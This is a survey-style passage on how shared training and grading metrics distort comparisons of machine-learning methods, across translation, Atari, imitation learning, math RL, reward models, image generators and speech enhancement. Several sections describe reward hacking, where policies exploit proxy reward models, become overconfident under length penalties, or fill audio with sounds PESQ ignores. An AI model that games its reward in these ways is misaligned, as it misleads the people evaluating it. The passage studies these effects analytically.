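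Tan and colleagues also compared selecting outputs by a metric with training on one. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model to translate from English to Chinese by reinforcement learning, with a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward. XCOMET rose from 73.62 to 78.01 and BLEU fell from 35.2 to 27.8. Selecting the best of 1,024 outputs from the model without this training raised XCOMET to 79.12 and left BLEU almost unchanged at 35.4. Nobody rated the trained model's translations, so the drop in BLEU may overstate the harm, as it did with MBR decoding. In a smaller model, adding BLEU to the reward prevented the drop.

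### Changes in 2026

After the 2025 result, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate all systems except obviously broken ones, and that it would no longer publish a preliminary ranking based on metrics.

The 2026 results show that older neural metrics have become less accurate at ranking translation systems. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces figures from that year's evaluation task for eight translation directions. On soft pairwise accuracy, which compares a metric's ranking of systems with the human one, chrF scored 0.890 and XCOMET-XXL 0.822. chrF, which simply counts shared characters, had become more accurate than the neural metric used to train Shy-hunyuan-MT. This would be expected if many developers now train on XCOMET or its relatives, but the figures don't test that explanation, and the metric could also have weakened because translations are harder to tell apart.

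Language-model judges did best, at up to 0.924, and developers have switched to them. Cohere used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge in *North Small Translate* (2026), citing the poor agreement of XCOMET and MetricX with human ratings. But developers have also begun to use language models to choose translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models compare candidates in pairs and vote for the best. A comparison that scores such a system with a similar judge would have the same problem as one that used COMET.

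The main metric in *Hy-MT3* averages the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also one of the systems tested, and it ranks first with its reasoning mode on, scoring 94.09 compared with 92.13 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. When GPT-OSS-120B judges the same benchmarks with the GEMBA prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, but the four scores are within 0.6 points of each other.

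## Reinforcement learning: which reward defines the task

A translation metric only estimates quality, but when the goal in a video game is to score highly, the game's official score is the quality Q itself. Reinforcement learning developed largely on problems of this kind. A game or simulator gives the agent (the program in training) a reward for its actions, and researchers report the total reward as the result.

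When researchers change the reward for some agents but report the original score for all of them, the comparison favors the agents trained on the original score. Researchers often have a good reason to change the reward, because raw scores can be hard to learn from. But an agent trained on a changed reward is then scored on something it wasn't trained to optimize, like the forecaster who predicts the median and is scored on squared error.

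### Clipped rewards in Atari games

DQN, a 2015 system from Google DeepMind, learned many Atari games with the same settings. Because the games award very different numbers of points, it clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet is worth 25 points and eating a ghost can be worth 1,600, but after clipping each counts as 1. An agent that can eat either two pellets or one 1,600-point ghost will learn to prefer the pellets, and will lose 1,550 points on the reported score.

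A method called Pop-Art, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, proposed, trains on the real points. The agent's network predicts the future reward of each action, and very large values make its updates unstable. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values and trains the network on

(value − μ) / σ

Whenever μ or σ changes, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, measured in points, stay the same. The normalized values stay small, and eating a ghost is still worth more than eating a pellet.

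Van Hasselt and colleagues trained the same algorithm on 57 games, both with clipping and with Pop-Art. They reported actual game scores, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. With Pop-Art, the agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher. It also scored much higher on Gopher and Centipede, and went from below 50% to nearly human level on Frostbite. But it did much worse than the clipped agent on Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

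The agent trained on real points also lost on Time Pilot, where it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Both agents gave less weight to later rewards and in effect planned only about a dozen seconds ahead, while the test lasted up to 30 minutes. So even the agent trained on real points was not training for exactly the score the researchers reported.

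Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4%, but the mean was 34% because some gains were very large. Pop-Art therefore won clearly by the mean but roughly tied with clipping by the median.

Later results also show that training on the reported score was not always an advantage. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learned all 57 games. Its median score was 110% of human performance after training on clipped rewards and 101% after training on unclipped ones. A baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and stayed close to 0% without it. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games. In these games, it mattered more that the network could learn from the reward than that the reward matched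 the test.

### Rewards for staying alive

A reward can also flatter a method by accident, as researchers found in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. One method, GAIL, trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. If D is the probability it assigns to an action being the expert's, a common choice of reward is

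reward = −log(1 − D)

This reward is always positive. If an episode ends when the agent fails, every extra step earns more reward, so the agent learns to avoid failing even if the discriminator contains no information about the expert.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found that the effect was large on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose official score includes a bonus for survival. The experiment fixed D at 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same reward at every step and no information from the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy the expert's actions directly. A good Hopper score is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned to imitate.

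The same reward is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. In a small example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead go back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move before finishing. With an ideal discriminator, the reward is about 0.30 for each move from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the move to the goal and almost nothing for going back. With a discount of 1% per step, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06, so the agent learns to delay. On simulated robot-arm tasks that rewarded speed, an agent trained with this reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

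Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, which earlier methods had implicitly set to zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that this fix can still hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some count as success.

### Rewards for a readable answer

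These problems with games and robots are now mostly of historical interest, but a similar problem affects language models trained on checkable answers. In mathematics, a program called a parser finds the final answer in a model's response and compares it with the correct one. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and often a small extra reward for the expected format, as in *RAVEC*. Most tests use a parser too, so a model without this training can lose credit for problems it has solved if the parser can't find its answers.

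Suppose a base model solves 65% of the problems but writes only 80% of its correct answers in a form the parser can read. Its score is 52%. Training that rewards only the format could raise this to 65% without the model solving any more problems. In the equation M = Q + E, the error E would go from −13 points to 0.

The choice of parser can change a comparison considerably, and it does not always favour the model with more training. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares base models with versions tuned to follow instructions on MATH500. Each model had 20 attempts at each problem, and two graders marked the same test. The scores are percentages.

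| Model | Base, standard grader | Tuned, standard grader | Base, Math-Verify | Tuned, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

Changing the grader cut the Qwen base model's lead from 10.8 points to 0.8 and reversed the ranking of the two Kimi models.

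### Understated baselines in seven papers

In 2025, several widely read papers reported that reinforcement learning could improve mathematical reasoning even when the reward carried little information. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including some of these, and found that most reported far too low a score for the starting models. They listed possible causes, including unreliable parsing, unsuitable sampling settings and limits on answer length. These problems can be fixed without training, so a gain that comes from fixing them is weak evidence for a training method.

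One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that ranged from correct answers to random numbers. It reported that the model scored about 49% on MATH500 before training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured 64.3% in a standardised test of the same model. The table adds the reported gains to a baseline of 49% and compares the results with 64.3%.

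| Reward | Reported gain | Implied score after training | Lead over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8 | 13.5 |
| Majority vote of the model's own answers | 26.5 | 75.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 73.6 | 9.3 |
| One training example | 24.4 | 73.4 | 9.1 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.4 | 6.1 |
| Format only | 16.4 | 65.4 | 1.1 |

With the higher baseline, the gain from the format reward almost disappears, as expected if the model had mainly learned to write readable answers. The gain from rewarding correct answers falls by about half but remains substantial.

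The last column is only a rough guide, because the two baselines come from different test setups. Better settings might also have raised the trained models' scores, in which case the true gains would be larger. Chandak and colleagues urged researchers to release trained models and their individual answers, which would let others test both versions in the same way.

The correct baseline is also debatable. Qwen's developers reported 55.4% in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), but they used worked examples in the prompt and tested on the full MATH benchmark, not the 500 problems in MATH500. *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo* both report about 64% for the model on MATH500, close to the measurement by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

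Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), started from 51.0% for the same model. It reports that adding the single training example to the prompt, without any training, raised the score to 75.4%. The model evidently had much of the ability already, and a better prompt was enough to bring it out.

However, parsing does not seem to explain the low baseline in that paper. Using a language model to judge the answers gave almost the same accuracy as the rule-based parser, so the base model was not simply failing to mark correct answers. The paper also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeated itself in up to about 20% of its responses on MATH500, compared with 2% for a Llama model. Some of the gain from training may have come from learning to stop instead of repeating itself, which is useful to anyone who runs the model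 but does not make it better at mathematics.

### Why weak rewards work on some models

Contamination could also explain some of these gains. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models could often reconstruct material from older mathematics benchmarks, while Llama 3 models rarely could. A model that had memorised some of the answers might need only slight reinforcement to produce them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) noted that noisy and random rewards work on Qwen2.5 but fail on Llama and OLMo models. *Spurious Rewards* itself reported that its weaker rewards often failed on those two families.

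Models' familiarity with the task explains the pattern, even if they have not memorised the answers. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of the surprising claims on different models and kinds of task. Training on one example or with inaccurate rewards worked only when the base model could already solve many of the test problems if given several attempts. On harder tasks, the models learned little from these techniques, but ordinary reinforcement learning still worked. The unusual methods had looked as good as ordinary training partly because researchers tested them on tasks where the models had little left to learn.

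A benchmark can also be too easy to show which method generalises better. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) compared reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions with reinforcement learning on its test questions, and the scores were nearly the same. If training on the test questions adds almost nothing, a high score cannot show that one training method has made more progress than another.

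### Results under one test procedure

Testing every model the same way avoids mismatched baselines. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, choosing suitable sampling settings for each. AIME is a US school mathematics contest, and the version used as a benchmark has 30 problems a year.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
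| Base model | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised MATH500 scores by 12 to 15 points over a properly measured baseline. But Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which these papers' headline comparisons can easily omit, scored even higher. Wang and Heckel's levelling experiment, described earlier, also suggests that much of the gain can be obtained with few resources.

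The gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 test and lost about one on the 2025 test. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to older tests. The evidence is weaker for any one model, because a single question is worth more than 3 points and AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

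This variation matters most when reported improvements are small. OpenRS reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning starting from that model, only DeepScaleR improved significantly across benchmarks. Supervised training on a stronger model's worked solutions gave more consistent gains.

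### One attempt or many

The ranking of two models can also depend on how many attempts each one gets. If a model's pass@1 on a problem is p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If after training it always solves the first and never solves the second, its average pass@1 rises from 20% to 50%, but its pass@20 falls from 94% to 50%.

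Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many. They concluded that training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without teaching them to solve new ones.

A high pass@k can come partly from luck, especially when the test checks only the final answer. In a forum discussion of the paper, *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a reader objected that a model with sufficiently varied output will eventually produce any possible solution. On AIME, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would solve about 23% of the problems.

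Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for the same decline with up to ten attempts. These are the changes from each model's starting point, in percentage points, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +6.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | +3.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
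| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| S1.1-7B | Worked solutions from a stronger model | +7.8 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

They concluded that the models' answers showed no consistent loss of variety, which is a fair reading of the small and mixed changes at pass@10. But DeepScaleR's gain nearly vanished by the tenth attempt, while the gain from worked solutions grew. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability. Ten attempts are also too few to test a claim about hundreds of attempts.

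In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that it only improves what a model can already sometimes do. In Verma's runs on real software bugs, only about 5% of a 14-billion-parameter model's attempts passed any test, and 146 steps of stable training did not help it solve more bugs. However, Verma also blames the small set of about 280 problems and rewards for activity that did not fix anything. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning still works on harder tasks, which suggests that it can give a model new abilities.

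The papers on pass@k training described earlier show that reinforcement learning can also reward success over several attempts. A model trained for pass@1 that loses on pass@100 may therefore have lost because its developers chose that objective, rather than because reinforcement learning cannot do better.

### When training reward and held-out accuracy disagree

Even when every method trains on the same reward, the method with the highest training reward may not do best on new questions. *RAVEC* compares its own method with five others on questions about images. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, and a variant called VGPO both reached higher training rewards than RAVEC but were less accurate on held-out questions. RAVEC's final accuracy was 45.9%, 3.3 points above the next best method.

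That lead is about five of the 160 held-out questions. The experiment used one random seed and 200 training steps, and the researchers were testing their own method, so it does not establish which algorithm is best. But it does show that ranking the methods by training reward alone would have given a different order.

Verma reports a similar disagreement in a comparison of ways to stabilise the training of a 30-billion-parameter model. GSPO reached the highest training reward, 0.617. COMBO, which adds random noise to how GSPO's model routes text through its network, ranked fourth on training reward but first on held-out mathematics problems, where its accuracy rose from 51% at step 40 to 65% at step 70.

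These results come from one practitioner's runs, and the training-reward ranking used a COMBO log that stopped near step 49. One chapter of Verma's book describes COMBO's lead as a sustained improvement on held-out problems, but another attributes it to ending the comparison at step 40 of a planned 100. Verma advises choosing the metric and the training budget before the comparison begins, and reporting every metric for every method.

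## Reward models and other learned scorers that both train and grade

Unlike a video game, a helpful reply or an attractive picture has no official score, so the training reward comes from a learned scorer. Developers often grade the finished model with the same scorer or a closely related one.

### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model usually starts as a language model, which developers alter so that it gives each response a number. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

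exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a 73% probability that the higher-scored option is chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The reward model learns only from the responses in its data, but a policy in training produces many others and moves towards whichever ones score highest. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the reward model's data. The reward model learns to reward length, so the policy learns to write answers longer than any in that data, and its score keeps rising even after the extra length has stopped improving the answers.

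### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking how far the score drifts from real quality would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy for a proxy's score, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

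They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the policy's outputs have changed, and d is its square root. For best-of-n selection, KL depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With the starting policy's score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

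reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α is roughly how fast quality rises at first, and β is how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both vary by method and proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The proxy's own score kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

According to the curves, which of two methods is better can depend on the amount of optimisation. The figures below are invented and describe best-of-n selection with two reward models, A (α = 1, β = 0.25) and B (α = 0.8, β = 0.1).

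| Candidates per prompt | d | Gold score with A | Gold score with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

A paper that compared the two methods at a single n could rank either one first, depending on n. Comparing their whole curves on a measure that neither method optimised would show where they cross.

Matching two methods on KL divergence from the initial policy does not make the comparison fair if the methods work differently. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same gain, and they advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. When they matched the methods on proxy score, the results looked more alike, but reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and later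 reached a higher peak gold score.

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues tested a penalty that developers often add to discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point. At a given distance from that point, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but their gold scores were no better. Anyone who graded the policies with the training reward model would have wrongly concluded that the penalty improved them, although Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings. In another experiment, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so grading them with the proxy would have done little to distort the comparison.

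The gold model is a convenient but doubtful substitute for people. It had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble human judges. If so, the real gap between score and quality would be larger than the one they measured.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with models from two families. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama derivative, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the gain depends on the number of labelled comparisons, M, as well as on the permitted KL, which they call K. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that

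gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. A curve of this form fitted their experiments closely, with an R² of 97 to 99%.

The limit depends on the square root of a logarithm of the number of labels, so extra labels raise it slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter if p is close to 1. When two methods are trained on different amounts of preference data, the one with fewer labels reaches its limit at a smaller K, so a test of both at the same K may take place after that method's quality has begun to fall.

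### How benchmarks grade reward models

Developers also need to compare reward models with each other. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used test for this, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a point when it scores the better response higher.

A benchmark can favour a reward model whose training data shares a source with the benchmark's responses or labels. For example, a reward model trained on pairs in which GPT-4's answer usually beats a weaker model's may learn to recognise GPT-4's style. If the benchmark's correct answers also come mostly from GPT-4, the reward model can score well by recognising that style without judging quality. Similarly, a reward model trained on one judge's verdicts will repeat some of that judge's mistakes, and a benchmark labelled by the same judge will count those mistakes as correct.

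*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that many of RewardBench's pairs came from the chatbot tests MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, although people checked the labels by hand. It also found that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a replacement mostly from unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. They checked the questions for overlap with 20 common evaluations and collected responses from 20 models. In most categories a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench.

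Malik and colleagues also trained reward models without tuning them to either benchmark. These models' scores on the two versions agreed more closely than those of other developers' models, which the researchers read as a possible sign that some developers had fitted their models to the first version. The new version's factuality labels come from two language models, and an answer was kept only if both gave the same verdict. A reward model trained on either one's verdicts could therefore still have an advantage.

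Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the responses they chose, so a high score is good evidence that a reward model will select well.

The benchmark score was much weaker evidence about how well a reward model would work in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 raised that average to around 60. Some of the highest-scoring ones hardly improved the policy because they had been built on a different model from it. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the policy's also lowered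 the results.

So two developers could correctly rank the same reward models differently because they start from different policies. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model.

### When removing one bias feeds another

Reward models tend to overrate long answers, and many papers propose ways to remove this bias. Their evidence is often an audit showing that, on a fixed set of responses, the corrected score no longer rises with length. That audit is a shared metric, because the correction works by removing the correlation that the audit measures.

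In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show what such an audit can miss. They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and applied a reward penalty for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
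| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and did not change accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU. But the model became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They argue that reward models also favour a confident tone, so a policy that can no longer raise its reward through length does so through confidence.

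A simple case shows why a fixed set of responses can't reveal the problem. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of normally distributed features, that it used to pay g for each unit of length, and that a penalty of strength k holds the policy near its starting point. Removing the payment for length changes the policy's average confidence by

−(g/k) × covariance of length and confidence in the starting policy's answers

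If g and k are both 1 and both features have a standard deviation of 1, the correction raises a policy's confidence by 0.4 when its shorter answers tend to be more confident, with a correlation of −0.4 between length and confidence. With the same reward model, correction and audit, the confidence of another policy doesn't change if it is uncorrelated with length.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. Every measurement on the audit responses is identical across the four, even if the auditor knows each response's true quality. After training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, one gets worse while picking up another bias, and one gets worse because the correction removed something useful.

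They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. The correction appeared to work on AlpacaEval responses, where it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. When the corrected models chose among several answers to each school mathematics problem in GSM8K, one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, two results got worse and two got better. They also surveyed 30 published correction methods, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

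Their advice to anyone publishing such a method has four parts:

- Use the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, and report how quality and other features of the answers change.
- Measure biases that the method did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
- Report the spread of the reward before and after the correction. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but makes the policy chase the reward harder.
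- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, and check whether adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes the result.

The first recommendation depends on having a trustworthy measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues can assume one in their proof, but in practice they used accuracy on factual questions, which wouldn't work for essays or advice. Monitoring a list of known biases also doesn't stop the policy from exploiting one that isn't listed.

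### Image metrics built on the same features

Image researchers face a similar difficulty with scorers that have never seen a human preference. The standard measure for comparing image generators has long been the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which estimates how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. It passes both sets through Inception-V3, a network trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network describes each picture with 2,048 numbers, called features. FID then compares the averages and spreads of these features. If there were only one feature, the formula would be

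FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

A lower FID is better. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues found that FID depends heavily on which ImageNet objects the Inception network detects. ImageNet has no category for faces, so when they tested a generator of human portraits, FID was most sensitive to objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

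They then lowered the FID without changing the generator. They produced 250,000 portraits and drew 50,000 of them with probabilities chosen to minimize the FID. To check whether the selection looked more like the photographs, they recalculated the distance with features from three other networks.

| Network that supplies the features | How it learned | Change in distance after selection |
|---|---|---|
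| Inception-V3 (shared) | Naming ImageNet objects | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Naming ImageNet objects | −37.0% |
| SwAV | Without category labels | −12.7% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures with captions | −4.3% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the pictures, despite a 66% drop that would normally count as a breakthrough. More than half of the gain still appeared when measured with ResNet-50, which played no part in the selection. But ResNet-50 had been trained on the same task with the same photographs, so it was a poor independent check.

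The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is an image generator trained against a network that was pretrained to classify ImageNet images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with an older generator, StyleGAN2, that had about the same FID. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its CLIP-based distance was much worse. An earlier study by Projected FastGAN's developers also found that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for small changes to a single model, but they warn about comparisons in which only one method has learned from ImageNet.

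### Training on one preference scorer and testing on others

Developers now more often train image generators on preference scorers such as PickScore and test them on other scorers of the same kind. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026), for example, trains on PickScore and describes ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and Aesthetic Score as independent evaluations. But PickScore, HPSv2.1 and Aesthetic Score all build on CLIP, so they may miss the same faults. ImageReward builds on a different network, BLIP. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) acknowledges possible leakage, because it used automatic metrics both to select its training examples and to grade the result.

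In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested how far gains from training on a reward carry over to other scorers. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards and tracked each version on eight scorers. HPS is the preference scorer HPSv2, GDino uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present, and ORM is a language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.

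Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt. Training on GDino or ORM did the opposite. PickScore builds on CLIP, like HPS and Aesthetic Score, but it did not rise steadily under any of the rewards.

None of the rewards reliably penalized distorted objects or extra limbs. On 202 pairs in which people had marked one picture as flawed, HPS scored the other picture higher only 53% of the time, Aesthetic Score 42%, and ImageReward 68%. A scorer that Hong and colleagues tuned to detect such flaws reached 80%, though this test closely matches its training objective.

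GPT-4o, which supplied none of the rewards, rated the trained models more favourably. The table shows its overall ratings on the WISE test, which combine agreement with the prompt, realism and appearance.

| Training reward | Janus-Pro, 1 billion parameters | Janus-Pro, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| GDino | 0.329 | 0.469 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 |
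| HPS and GDino | 0.379 | 0.516 |

Every reward improved the small model. On the larger model, HPS training raised GPT-4o's rating of appearance from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its rating of realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and the overall rating fell. A preference scorer may help more when the generator is weak, just as selection by a metric helped weak translation models more.

Ban and colleagues trained versions of a much stronger generator, FLUX.2-dev, with different rewards, then had two language models compare each version's pictures with the original model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained version won. The third row uses the recipe from *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which trains on PickScore, HPSv2.1, GenEval and two other scorers. That recipe had improved a smaller generator on several metrics that were not used in training.

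| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Reward model trained on Arena votes | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| DiffusionNFT recipe | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Ban and colleagues' method with the Arena reward model | 66.0 | 57.2 |
| Ban and colleagues' method with PickScore | 62.6 | 62.3 |

Neither preference scorer clearly improved the generator on its own, and the two judges disagreed about which was better. Ban and colleagues' method adds checklists of what each prompt asks for and withholds the preference reward from pictures with known tricks, such as unrequested garbled text. Gemini models wrote the checklists, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was used to choose which stage of training to report, so its ratings may favor the method. GPT-5.4 gave a lower figure than Gemini for the version with the Arena reward model, but almost the same figure for the version with PickScore. Both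 judges rated both versions above the original.

### Speech models trained on a listening metric

The clearest evidence from human judges comes from speech enhancement, the task of removing noise from recordings. Its usual metric, PESQ, comes from a 2001 telephone standard. PESQ compares the cleaned recording with a noise-free original and predicts how listeners would rate the cleaned one on a scale from 1 to 5.

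de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same network twice, once to minimise squared error and once to maximise PESQ. POLQA is the official successor to PESQ, and the word error rate shows how well speech recognition software copes with the result.

| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.3 |
| Network trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 7.6 |
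| Network trained on PESQ | 3.82 (shared) | 1.46 | 8.5 |

In a blind test, ten audio experts rated one system's output the worst of all, below the untreated noisy recordings, although its PESQ score of 3.82 would have suggested a state-of-the-art system. The system had filled the recordings with high-pitched sounds that PESQ barely penalises.

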